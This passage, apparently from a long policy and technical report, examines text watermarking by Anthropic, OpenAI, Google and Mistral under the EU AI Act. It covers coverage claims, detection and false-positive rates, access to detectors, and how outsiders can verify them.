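In early December, Anthropic listed 19 models on the help page. One column covered text from its own products, including the Claude app, the API and the programming tool Claude Code, and another covered text from the cloud services AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Six older models carried the warning that the mark may be unreliable when sampling settings are changed. Besides temperature, the warning covered top_k, which limits the model to a fixed number of its most likely tokens, and top_p, which limits it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

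The list had been shorter three weeks before. On 13 November, Anthropic listed 18 models:

| Claude models | Text watermark, as listed on 13 November |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's own products and cloud services |
| Mythos 5; Opus 4.7 | The same, with the rollout on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, due to finish by 10 November |
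| Sonnet 4.6 | The same as Opus 4.7, but not reliable if a customer changes the sampling settings |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5; Haiku 4.5 | Incomplete |

By early December, around the legal deadline for older systems, Anthropic had added Opus 3 and extended the sampling warning from one model to six.

A general promise to watermark Claude's text is hard to test because a single answer, marked or unmarked, can't prove or refute it. An entry in the table is much easier to check. For example, a researcher with access to the detector could test whether Sonnet 5 marks its text on Google Cloud by generating 50 essays of 1,000 tokens there at the default settings, and another 50 in Anthropic's own app. If the detector finds the watermark in most of the essays from the app and none from Google Cloud, the Google Cloud entry is almost certainly wrong. Without the essays from the app, the researcher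 couldn't rule out that the detector is weak.

Nineteen models on Anthropic's products and three cloud services make up to 76 combinations, and the watermark could be missing from one while it works in the others, as happened during the delay on Bedrock. Anthropic says on the same page that it applies the watermark "at the model level", so that text carries it whichever product the text comes from. A customer who relied on that statement could have expected watermarks on Bedrock before they were available there.

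The table still leaves much unspecified. The sampling warning, that output "may not reliably carry" the mark, is compatible with any test result. The November page also gave no false positive rate, detection rate or minimum length, so a researcher would have to decide how many of the 50 essays the detector ought to find. Anthropic also updates the page without listing changes, so someone who found an unmarked answer from Opus 4.6 would need a saved copy from the right date to show whether the answer contradicted anything Anthropic had said.

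### The objections

Gruber's main objection was that the watermark must make text worse "by definition", because it sometimes makes the model's best word less likely. The tests on SynthID-Text provide little evidence that watermarking makes prose worse. He was also describing an older technique, which sorts words into green and red lists and makes the green ones more likely. That technique can change a word's average probability across keys.

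404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* also complained that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. Anthropic had invited the criticism by writing that the choice between "grey" and "overcast" usually doesn't matter much to the reader. The choice may matter to a writer, but Claude chose between them partly at random even without a watermark.

Many of the other critics used Claude on their own writing. GeekWire reported that the radio host Erick Erickson, who had replaced Grammarly with Claude for proofreading, complained that his work would now carry a mark attributing it to Claude. Complex reported similar objections from the attorney Peter Harrell, who wanted his writing copy-edited, and the political scientist Maya Sen, who dictates and has AI clean up the transcript. Commenters on the forum Hacker News pointed out that writers with dyslexia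 may work similarly.

Other users admitted that they didn't want clients or teachers to detect that AI had generated work they were expected to do themselves, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt*. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* quotes a Reddit commenter who thought the only reason to object to the watermark was to lie to people. The article accepts that wanting to hide AI use can look self-serving, but argues that the watermark cannot show whether someone's use of AI was wrong.

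Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), had no sympathy for people who wanted to cheat. He expected the burden to fall on people who use AI responsibly, because a watermark shows only whether AI was used, not how. James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes, said the watermark is weakest against deliberate deception. Padolsey's web app, Declaude, rewrites AI text as plainer prose, which could also remove the watermark.

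Another developer, Guillaume Meyer, released a tool specifically to remove Claude's watermark. The legal scholar Edwards (2026) concluded in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that Meyer had not broken the AI Act, because its marking duty applies only to providers. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid users to bypass its "protective measures", which might cover such a tool, but she doubted that the company would want the further anger a lawsuit would cause. She also thought the tool did not put Anthropic in breach of the Act, because of its feasibility clause.

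### Whether customers left

On 11 August Gruber wrote that the watermark "ought to be poison to the Claude brand". Michael Lopp, who writes the blog Rands in Repose, titled his post "RIP Claude". John Ennis, an influencer who covers maths and AI, posted a screenshot of his cancelled subscription, and Gizmodo found many other people on X who said they had cancelled.

According to Gizmodo, Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not increased since the announcement. Unlike readers of X, the company can count cancellations, but it had an interest in sounding reassuring and was speaking only days after the news broke. Its statement does not cover people who kept their subscriptions but used Claude less, or people who decided not to sign up.

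Still, the statement is some evidence against a sudden wave of cancellations. In OpenAI's 2023 survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. If a similar share of Claude subscribers felt that way and one in ten of them had cancelled within a week, Anthropic would have lost about 3% of its subscribers, which should have shown up in its figures. Most subscribers may not have heard the news. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg told its clients that the watermark itself might not matter much to most companies.

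鉅亨網's *退訂潮？* ("A wave of cancellations?", 2026), an article from a Taiwanese financial news site, reported an outside tracker's estimates that growth in Claude Code's annualised revenue had fallen from more than 600% to 5.2%, with revenue at about $15.1 billion. The estimates ended on 10 August, the day before the press reported the watermark, so the watermark can hardly have caused the slowdown.

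Later reports do not separate the watermark from other complaints. In September, InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026) named the hidden mark as a major reason some paying users were leaving. It also listed usage limits, restrictions on other companies' autonomous agents and rivals' features, but did not say how many people had left for any of these reasons.

No public data appear to isolate the watermark's effect on cancellations. Anthropic could estimate it better by comparing cancellations in the United States and Europe. Since October, switching from Claude to ChatGPT has let Americans avoid a text watermark, but not Europeans. If people were leaving to avoid the mark, cancellations should have risen more in the United States than in Europe after that date. The difference would probably be small, since Europeans can also switch to an unmarked model. GeekWire columnist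 and computer scientist Oren Etzioni mentions xAI's Grok and models that people can run themselves.

### When a correct detection leads to a wrong conclusion

A person can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct detection. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

Translation is the clearest case. If someone writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the mark is as strong as in an article Claude wrote from scratch. In Etzioni's example, an author asks Claude to condense a memo, and the summary is marked even though every idea in it came from the author. Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark* warns lawyers that a brief they wrote and sent to Claude for grammar or style edits may carry the same kind of mark as one Claude drafted entirely. Axios' *Anthropic's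 text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press releases.

An invented example shows how often this could happen with a good detector. Suppose that, of 1,000 student essays, Claude wrote 100, translated or heavily edited 200 that students had written, and had no part in the other 700. The detector flags 90 of the essays Claude wrote, 100 of those Claude translated or edited, and 7 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 1%.

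The detector has flagged 197 essays, and Claude was involved in 190 of them. But a teacher who took every positive result as proof that Claude wrote the essay would misjudge 107 students, or 54% of those flagged. A stricter threshold could remove most of the seven false positives, but it would help the other 100 students much less because their essays do contain the watermark.

Anthropic and its critics disagree mainly about how much editing by Claude it takes to leave a detectable mark. Anthropic says that a lightly proofread text contains little or nothing for the watermark to attach to, because nearly all the words are the person's. Gruber replied that anyone who uses Claude for proofreading now risks having a detector flag the whole text.

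Aaronson's score gives a rough idea of the risk, although Claude uses a different one. Take an essay of 1,000 tokens in which Claude copies most of the writer's words, which adds almost no signal, and makes an even choice between two options each time it changes something. With a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of a positive result would be:

| Tokens Claude chose freely | Chance of a positive result |
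|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 20 | about 2% |
| 150 | about 50% |
| 300 | about 99% |

Anthropic is therefore right about a quick proofread of a short text. Etzioni agrees that correcting punctuation leaves no room for a mark, and thinks Erickson might have nothing to worry about. But if Claude freely chose 3% of the tokens, the chance of a positive result would rise from about 3% for the 1,000-token essay to about 40% for a 20,000-token report. A dissertation polished by Claude could end up with a detectable mark even if Claude changed only a word or two in each sentence.

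Someone may also draw the wrong conclusion years later. Etzioni points out that an essay a student hands in during her first year will still carry the watermark when someone gets a detector two years later. By then she may struggle to show what she asked Claude to do.

Writing in The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, Edwards argues that Anthropic's watermark "solves the wrong provenance problem". She expects many mistakes before people agree on where human writing ends and machine-supported writing begins. She compares the mark to a car's registration, which identifies the registered keeper but not necessarily who was driving when an accident happened. She worries that platforms will start to treat a mark, or its absence, as a sign that a text is deceptive or even untrue. According to a UK parliamentary briefing she cites from earlier in 2026, no major platform was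 yet filtering content by watermark.

Critics also argue that Anthropic could have avoided some of these problems by marking less text. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark applies to grammar corrections, which the law exempts. Edwards replies that the exemption lets companies leave such text unmarked but doesn't forbid them to mark it. In her view, what other people infer from a mark is more a problem of social norms than Anthropic's fault, since the company was open about the mark's limits.

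To exempt proofreading from the watermark, Anthropic would have needed software to recognise proofreading requests, and a student could have avoided the mark by pasting in a rough outline and asking Claude to "correct" it into an essay. Because Anthropic marks everything, it also cannot explain a missing mark in a long, freely worded answer from a model on the list by saying that the user asked only for proofreading.

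## OpenAI's EU watermark of 2026 and its error rates

OpenAI took a much narrower approach than Anthropic. On 5 October 2026, two months after Article 50 began to apply, it announced that it would start marking some text with a new watermark called textGrain. Two years earlier, it had explained why it was holding back a finished text watermark. In August 2026, OpenAI's marking still mostly covered images and audio, according to Axios. In response to a question about text on a help page that month, OpenAI said that it aimed to extend its provenance signals.

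### The plan and what came of it

In the EU, "eligible" text from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex would start to carry the watermark over the following weeks, on every subscription plan. From 5 October, API customers in any country could turn it on for selected models, but it would be off by default. OpenAI was also working with cloud companies to offer the option, and had not said whether textGrain would ever become the default worldwide, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*.

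Rijo notes that OpenAI did not name the API models or give the criteria that make text from ChatGPT or Codex eligible. If someone in Berlin got an unmarked answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI could therefore reply that the answer was not eligible. Anthropic's list of models, by contrast, has entries that a test could show to be wrong.

The legal deadline for older systems fell on 2 December, eight weeks after the announcement. OpenAI does not appear to have announced by then that the rollout had reached everyone in the EU, and no outside researcher appears to have published a test of ChatGPT's text there. In late October Sander and colleagues wrote that OpenAI "deploys textGrain", but they cited OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI may well have finished on time without saying so, but users had no way to tell because they can't see the mark.

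The grace period did not cover systems that first reached the market after 2 August. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. If these models counted as new systems, their text should have carried a mark in the EU before OpenAI had announced one. OpenAI could argue that the models were only updates to ChatGPT, which had been on the market since 2022.

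OpenAI also promised to release textGrain as open source and to add details to its technical report "in the coming weeks". It seems to have done neither by early November. Sander and colleagues wrote that the code was not public, and OpenAI's list of releases still had no entry for it on 10 November. OpenAI listed no fuller textGrain report among its publications between 26 October and 6 November, although it could have updated the existing report without a new entry. No announcement of the code or the fuller report appears to have followed by early December.

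### How textGrain limits the key

Under Aaronson's rule, the key and the preceding tokens fully determine the next word. textGrain gives the key an "entropy budget", a maximum share of the model's freedom of choice that the key may use up. The rest stays random. For each token, the server does the following:

1. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks, to fill a table with random numbers, and to pick one column of that table. The table has a row for each block.
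2. It adds up the model's probabilities for the words in each block.
3. It calculates how likely each block should be in each column, favouring blocks with high numbers there. Averaged over the columns, every block must keep the probability that the model gave it, and the key must stay within its budget.
4. It draws a block using the probabilities for the chosen column, and then a word from that block. Both draws use ordinary random numbers.

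Take the weather sentence again, with "overcast" at 60% and "grey" at 40%. Suppose that each word has a block to itself, that the table has only two columns, and that the key's numbers favour "overcast" in column 1 and "grey" in column 2. The budget then determines how strongly the column affects the choice:

| Entropy the key may use up | Chance of "overcast" in column 1 | Chance of "overcast" in column 2 |
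|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 87% | 33% |
| 50% | 97% | 23% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% |

The two columns are equally likely, so "overcast" still averages 60% in every row. With a budget of 25%, someone who asks the same question twice can easily get two different answers. But the server still writes "grey" 13% of the time in column 1, where the key favours "overcast", and each such word weakens the evidence that the text is marked.

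The detector uses the key to rebuild the blocks, the table and the column, then looks up the number for each word's block. It converts these numbers to values between 0 and 1 and adds them up with the same formula as Aaronson's detector.

This sum does not use all the evidence in the text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that when an editor has replaced a fixed share of the words, the sum's rate of missed marks falls more slowly with length than it could, and they propose a better test that needs no extra information. Sander and colleagues gave more weight to words where the model had several plausible options. In their own version of textGrain, this raised the share of 200-token answers detected from 91% to 97%. OpenAI could therefore get better at detecting text it has already marked, without changing the watermark.

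### Detection rates under favourable conditions

OpenAI reported that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. The Code of Practice requires a mark only on text of at least 200 tokens. At that length, the detector misses about one marked passage in five, even on a fairly easy subject. OpenAI warned that good results under ideal conditions do not guarantee "reliable detection in everyday use".

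The two figures also suggest that some passages carry a much weaker signal than others. If every passage carried the same signal per token, doubling the length should have raised the detection rate from 80% to about 98%, but OpenAI measured 95%.

Meta's researchers got better results with their version of textGrain, even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They detected 91% of 200-token answers from a small Qwen model, 86% from a Llama model and 71% from a larger Qwen model. OpenAI's figures could still be right, because detection depends on the model's settings. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7, which makes word choices more predictable, detection fell to 55%. That corresponds to about 80% at OpenAI's laxer threshold, by the normal approximation. The researchers also caution that OpenAI's deployed settings may differ from theirs.

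OpenAI called its detection rates for mathematics "substantially lower", but the text of its post gives no percentages. The Meta tests give some idea of how low they could be. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the researchers detected 3% of answers from the first 256 tokens, 22% from the first 1,024 and 38% from the first 2,048. These tests used speculative decoding with the method OpenAI recommends for textGrain in its report. In a separate test without speculative decoding, they detected 46% of answers to programming problems from 256 tokens. All these results are for a false positive rate of 0.1%, so detection rates at a 1% false positive rate would be higher.

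OpenAI also said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it had tried, including SynthID-Text, but according to Rijo it published no figures for the comparison. The Meta results mostly support the claim. When the researchers set the two methods to produce equally varied answers, the detector found 89% of the 200-token answers marked by each method. Under speculative decoding, the detection rate was 84% for textGrain and 50% for SynthID-Text, though textGrain produced 5% fewer tokens in each round of drafting and checking. SynthID-Text did slightly better on the programming problems, at 50%.

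Abu-Fadel reports that OpenAI published benchmark scores for answers with and without the watermark, textGrain. In the AIME tests, the model solved 69.7% of the problems with textGrain and 71.1% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### The 17% figure for edited text

The 17% detection rate after a quarter of the words change comes from the headline of Rijo's article. The headline omits the length of the passages and how the testers changed the words, both of which strongly affect the detection rate.

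Suppose the passages had 200 tokens and the detector calculates each score from a token and the two before it. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 42% of the scores stay the same, and detection should fall from 80% to about 16%. If they instead replace one continuous quarter of the passage, nearly 75% of the scores stay the same, and detection should fall to about 52%. The reported figure therefore looks like the result of scattered replacements. Meta's researchers saw a similar drop when they replaced words at random. Detection fell from 91% to 63% when they replaced 10% of the words, and to 24% when they replaced 20%.

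The length of the test passages is harder to infer, because a test on 400-token passages would give about 14% if each score depended on four tokens, which is also close to 17%. For student essays of 1,000 tokens edited in the same way, the detector should find the mark in about three quarters if 17% is the rate for 200 tokens, but in fewer than half if it is the rate for 400.

Rewriting the full text makes the watermark harder to detect than either kind of replacement does. When Meta's researchers had another language model paraphrase the watermarked answers, they could detect only 5% of them.

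### What a 1% false positive rate means

The chance that a flagged essay is unmarked depends on how many of the tested essays are marked, and it can be much higher than the detector's 1% false positive rate. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, and the detector performs as OpenAI reported for 200-token passages. If 100 essays carry the watermark, the detector correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. If only 10 carry it, the detector correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990.

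The table adds the same calculation for a detection rate of 17%.

| Marked essays out of 1,000 | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 17% | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| 10 | 17% | about 2 | about 10 | 15% |

Editing causes the detector to miss more watermarked essays but not to flag more unmarked ones, so a larger share of its flags are false. In the last row, a flagged essay is much more likely than not to be unmarked. Even a correct flag does not show how the student used the model.

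The university could ask for a stricter threshold. The next table shows the effect on 10 marked essays. The first row uses OpenAI's detection rate, and the other rows are estimates that assume every marked passage carries the same signal.

| False positive rate | Detection rate at 200 tokens | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 8 | about 10 |
| 0.1% | about 50% | 5 | about 1 |
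| 0.01% | about 25% | 2 or 3 | about 0.1 |

The strictest threshold would produce one false flag in about ten batches of essays, but it would miss three quarters of the watermarked essays. It is probably the right choice for disciplinary cases, because a false accusation does more harm than a missed watermark. A website that only wants to estimate how much AI text it receives could accept the 1% false-positive rate and subtract the expected number of false flags.

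With longer passages, a detector can have a lower false positive rate without missing more watermarked text. By the same estimate, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would find about 80% of watermarked 400-token passages, the same share it would find of 200-token passages with a rate of 1%. The university should therefore test whole essays. If it cut each essay into five passages and flagged any essay with at least one positive result, the false positive rate per essay would rise from 1% to 4.9%.

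To find out how many false flags a stricter threshold leaves, a classifier's operator needs many essays by similar writers, but a watermark's operator can test one essay repeatedly with keys that the company has never used. Sander and colleagues tested each of 10,000 unmarked answers with ten such keys, which gave them 100,000 results for setting their thresholds.

The same method could help a student who disputes a result. OpenAI could score her essay with 10,000 unused keys, and if the detector works properly, about 100 of the scores should exceed the 1% threshold. A much higher number would mean that something about her text makes false flags more likely, such as repetition that the detector fails to filter out. There is no comparable check for a classifier that flags text based on its style.

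The calculated rate is an average over possible keys, but a company may use the same key for a long time. If 30 students quote the same paragraph from an assignment, the detector gives that paragraph nearly the same score in every essay. A paragraph that happens to score high under that key could push many of the essays towards the threshold at once, so the university should remove shared quotations before testing.

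### Regional marking, opt-in marking and a global default

Nemecek and colleagues note that Anthropic turned its watermark on by default and gave users no way to switch it off. OpenAI leaves the choice to its API customers, who can decide how marking fits "their transparency obligations". People who use a customer's app have no say and may not know whether its text is watermarked.

Developers also have less freedom to leave textGrain off in the EU than elsewhere. If a company in Paris builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model without textGrain, it needs another way to comply with the marking rule.

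OpenAI's approach puts it at little competitive disadvantage. Its main rivals have the same duty in the EU, and the United States has no federal rule that requires watermarks, as the Washington think tank CEPA points out. OpenAI gave a different reason for starting in one region, saying it wanted "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". That is sensible given these error rates, though it also suits a company worried about losing users.

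Marking also takes computing time. Meta's version of textGrain added 1 to 3 milliseconds per token, or 2% to 6% of the time one of the test models needed for each token. A stripped-down version took 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds, and OpenAI's own code may be even faster. Even a small percentage could matter at ChatGPT's scale.

Opt-in marking shifts the competitive problem to OpenAI's customers. A company in Texas that sells a writing assistant would gain little by switching the watermark on and could lose users to a competitor that left it off. Outside the EU, the customers most likely to opt in are probably those whose own clients ask for marked text, or those that expect Europeans to use their output.

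Regional marking also misses text that is generated outside the EU and read inside it. If half of the ChatGPT text that a French publisher receives comes from accounts outside the EU, a detector that finds 80% of marked passages will find only 40% of all the ChatGPT text the publisher receives. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it would handle text generated outside the EU for European readers, such as a New York agency's advertisements for a French client.

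The three approaches also differ in how easily a researcher with access to the detector can test them:

- **Global default:** The researcher can generate ten 200-token answers about psychology from any account. At a detection rate of 80%, the chance that the detector misses all ten is about one in ten million, so ten negative results would be strong evidence that the company was not marking this text.
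- **Regional marking:** The same ten negative results could mean that the account did not count as European, that the rollout had not reached it, or that its text was not eligible. The researcher would need accounts in several EU countries and a clear definition of eligibility.
- **Opt-in marking:** The researcher can generate 50 answers with the setting on and 50 with it off, using the same model and prompts. This would measure the detection rate and the effect on quality better than a global default allows, because a global default leaves no unmarked answers for comparison.

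The opt-in test works only for text that the researcher generates through the API, so it can't show whether another app's developer has turned the watermark on or whether ChatGPT marks its answers in the EU. All of these tests also depend on OpenAI's detector, whose results nobody else can confirm. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, makes the same point about such watermarks.

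## Who may use the detectors

Readers can't see a text watermark, so it is useful only to people who can run the detector. In early December 2026, the public could check an image file from ChatGPT or Claude for signs of its origin, but not a paragraph from either.

### Access at each company

Anthropic's text detector is in "private preview", and organisations apply for access through a form. Anthropic accepts the kinds of experts named in the EU's Code, such as regulators, journalists and universities. It also admits some businesses that need to check the marks on their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. The company plans to widen access but gives no date. Its free Claude Content Checker is open to everyone but reads only the signed metadata in files.

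Although Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, the only civil society groups it mentions as detector users are in the EU. A group in Kenya may receive as much marked text as one in Belgium, but only the Belgian group clearly qualifies for access.

Rijo reports that OpenAI has accepted applications from researchers and expert organisations since 5 October and decides case by case. Its tool shows only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and does not identify the user or reveal the conversation. OpenAI gives wider access to its detection tools for other media. It launched a public verification tool for images in May 2026, and in July added audio and an API through which other companies can run checks.

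Google was slow to open its SynthID Detector to the public, and the tool, which checks other media, does not accept text. It launched in May 2025 with a waiting list for journalists, researchers and media professionals. A year later, mvidmar (2026) complained that ordinary people still had to ask Gemini whether it had made an image. Google opened the detector to everyone in October 2026. The company does not appear to have announced another way for outsiders to test a passage for Gemini's watermark, though it has signed the Code and must therefore provide a detector to experts at least.

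The French developer Mistral introduced its text watermark on 2 December, the day the transition for older systems ended. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* announced a detection API and a public verification page at the same time. *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company does not keep the files it analyses. It is unclear from that description whether a reader can paste in a paragraph. If so, Mistral is the only one of these four companies to offer the public a test for text.

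A negative result from Mistral's detector would often mean little, however. The company always marks text in its chat app, Vibe, but developers who use its API have to switch marking on. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* that the company also leaves source code and transcripts unmarked.

| Company | Who can test text | What the text detector reports | What anyone can check |
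|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Eligible organisations and some businesses | Whether it finds a Claude mark | Signed metadata in files |
| OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Whether it finds an OpenAI mark | Images and audio |
| Google | No outside access announced | Not applicable | SynthID marks in media other than text |
| Mistral | Possibly anyone | How likely unmarked text is to score as high | Files, through the verification page |

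Meta and Microsoft signed the same section of the Code, so they must give experts the same access. xAI did not sign it and only has to meet the Act's general requirement that its output be detectable.

### A yes-or-no answer or a probability

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a detector, TextOrca, that calculates a p-value for each passage, which is the chance that a text without the mark would score at least as high. The company reports detecting 91% to 95% of marked 256-token answers at a target false positive rate of 0.1%.

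A university learns more from a p-value than from a yes-or-no answer. Suppose one essay has a p-value of 0.009 and another has a p-value of one in a billion. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would report a watermark in both, and a university that saw only that result would have to treat the two students alike. But about nine in every 1,000 unmarked essays would score at least as high as the first essay, while only about one in a billion would score at least as high as the second.

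The p-value is easy to misread too. Like a false positive rate, it does not give the chance that a flagged essay is unmarked.

### The case for restricting access

OpenAI said it was keeping its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Both risks grow when anyone can run as many tests as they like. Suppose someone who dislikes a blogger tests 50 of her posts, none of which is watermarked. At a false positive rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that the detector flags at least one. The critic could then publish that result and leave out the rest.

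Missed watermarks cause the opposite mistake, which is to take AI text for human writing. A copywriter could show a client a negative result as proof that no AI was involved, even though OpenAI's detector misses about one in five watermarked 200-token passages on an easy subject. OpenAI warns that text watermarks do not prove human authorship, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

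Unlimited queries would also help people who want to remove or forge a watermark. Restricting access reduces this risk because the company knows who is using the detector and can cut off anyone who misuses it.

OpenAI's practice with images weakens the argument about misreading. Its public tool for images and audio can miss marks too, and *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* lists the reasons, such as stripped metadata or a watermark damaged by cropping. The company evidently thinks the public can handle an inconclusive result if a help page explains it. Better reasons to treat text differently are that ordinary editing easily damages a text watermark and that a false flag on an essay can lead to a charge of cheating.

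### The case against restricting access

*Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026), published by the news site EUobserver on 2 December, reported that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had generated a text. Aaronson told the site that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Under his design at OpenAI, as thezvi describes it in *This Is Fine*, the company would provide an API that let anyone look for the watermark.

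Restricting access by profession does little to prevent the most damaging false accusations, because universities, which discipline students, can apply for access. In 2024 OpenAI worried that a detector would stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. A university with access can still do this, and a student who wants to challenge the result cannot run the test herself.

She could ask another approved organisation to repeat the test. That would expose a misreported result but not a fault in the detector, because both organisations would use the same one. The signed record that the Code requires has the same limit.

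Only the company that made a detector can therefore check whether a text carries its watermark. ArentFox Schiff expects that watermarks could become evidence in disputes about authorship, but says it is unclear how much weight a court should give them. The company may also have a stake in the result, as in Daniel Filan's example of investigators asking OpenAI about a terrorist's letter.

Ball points out that Article 50(5) of the AI Act requires information about AI content to reach people by the time they first see it. Even with wider access, a detector cannot do that for a reader who never thinks to use one. She suggests that companies at least explain, next to the button that generates the content, which outputs carry a mark and who can check it. This would take little effort, but it would inform the person who generates the text, not the person who receives it.

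### One text and many detectors

A reader who doesn't know where a text came from also has to decide which detector to try. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines 100 companies that all run the same open model, such as one from DeepSeek. Each marks its output with its own key to comply with the AI Act, so a reader would have to query 100 detectors. Hof could not establish how many companies run open models for customers but thinks there are probably hundreds.

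The number of detectors grows in this way because the company that runs a model adds the mark, even if another company developed the model. Mistral, for example, also marks text that other developers' models produce in Vibe, according to Williams. A positive result from its detector would therefore not show that a Mistral model wrote the text.

Querying all the detectors also raises the risk of a false positive. If each of 100 detectors has a false positive rate of 1%, an unmarked text has a 63% chance of triggering at least one of them. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.01%. By the normal approximation, a detector for a watermark as strong as OpenAI's would then find just under 30% of marked 200-token passages, down from 80%, and about 60% of 400-token passages, down from 95%.

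A negative result from every detector would not show that a person wrote the text. Hof notes that readers can draw conclusions from a missing mark only if most AI text carries one. If a company runs an open model without a watermark, the detectors would miss the text it produces.

### Possible remedies

**A shared query service** would let a reader submit a text once. The service would forward it to every participating company, and each would run its own detector and return a result without disclosing its key. This is one way signatories of the Code can make their detectors work together by February 2027.

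The service should collect p-values from the companies, because it cannot correct yes-or-no answers for the number of detectors. It could then multiply the lowest p-value by the number of detectors. If the lowest of 100 p-values were 0.00005, the corrected value would be 0.005, which is still fairly good evidence of a mark. If the lowest were 0.009, the corrected value would be 0.9, and the service should report that it found no mark.

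Sending every text to 100 companies would be bad for privacy, particularly if the text is a leaked memo or a student's disputed essay. Hof also argues that even willing companies need institutions to make their systems work together. Someone would have to pay for a shared service, decide who may join and deal with a company that stops answering. A service run by the largest developers could start sooner, but it would leave out most companies that run open models.

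**A trusted intermediary**, such as a public laboratory, could run the detectors itself. If it held the keys, the developer would no longer be the only one able to check for its watermark, and the text would not have to leave the laboratory. But holding the keys would also attract hackers. Hof warns that once the key to a popular watermark leaks, neither finding the mark nor failing to find it means much. An intermediary that only passed queries on to the companies would avoid this danger, but readers would still depend on the companies' answers.

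I think an intermediary that holds keys makes the most sense for courts and serious disciplinary cases, where independence matters most and there are few texts to check. It could accept requests from the accused as well as the accuser.

**Rate-limited public access** would serve more people. A company could let each account test a few passages a day, refuse anything under 400 tokens and use a false positive rate of 0.01%. The critic with 50 unmarked blog posts would have a 0.5% chance of finding one wrongly flagged as watermarked, if the posts were long enough to test. By OpenAI's figures, the detector would still find about 60% of marked 400-token passages on an easy subject. People could get around the daily limit by opening more accounts, so the limit would slow attempts to defeat the watermark but not prevent them.

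A company that rejects public access could still let people test a text they are accused of using its model to write. The accused person could submit the disputed passage and the accuser's signed record, and receive the p-value and an explanation of what a positive result can mean. Since an approved organisation would already have tested each text, the company would reveal little new information about its watermark. The usual arguments for restricting access are weak here, because the accusation has already been made and the accused person has the most to lose from a mistake.

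## What outsiders can check about a deployed watermark

Most people cannot run a text watermark detector, so what they can check about a company's promise depends on their access. Anyone with an account can send prompts and study the answers. An approved organisation can also query the company's detector, and a regulator may be able to inspect the key, the code and the logs. A company could also adopt a different kind of watermark that anyone can verify. The table shows how far each of these four levels of access lets outsiders check the six claims in a promise to watermark text.

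| Claim | Prompts only | Company's detector | Key, code and logs | Publicly verifiable mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mark exists | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coverage | No | For the settings tested | For all text | For the settings tested |
| Error rates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No loss of quality | If users can switch marking off | If users can switch marking off | Yes | If users can switch marking off |
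| No identification of users | Partly | No | Mostly | No |
| Outsiders can run the detector | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Unusual spaces in ChatGPT's text

The simplest check needs only a text editor that displays every character. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* reports that in 2025 the company Rumi Technologies found narrow no-break spaces in longer answers from two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. These spaces look like ordinary ones but have a different character code, and Rumi took them for a watermark. OpenAI replied that they were an unintended "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", a form of training by trial and error.

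Aragon Research thought the spaces were too regular to be random, but a habit picked up in training would be regular too. The spaces would also make a poor watermark, because anyone can remove them with find-and-replace and French typography uses the same character before some punctuation marks. A user replying to Patrik on OpenAI's forum reported the same spaces from GPT-5, treated them as a formatting nuisance, and avoided them by telling the model not to use them.

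Inspecting the characters could show whether the spaces were there, but not whether anyone had put them there on purpose. Inspection is more useful for testing a denial, such as Anthropic's statement that its watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. Nemecek and colleagues point out that this is the only one of the company's assurances that outsiders can test on Claude itself, and users' inspections have so far been consistent with it.

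### Looking for a watermark with prompts

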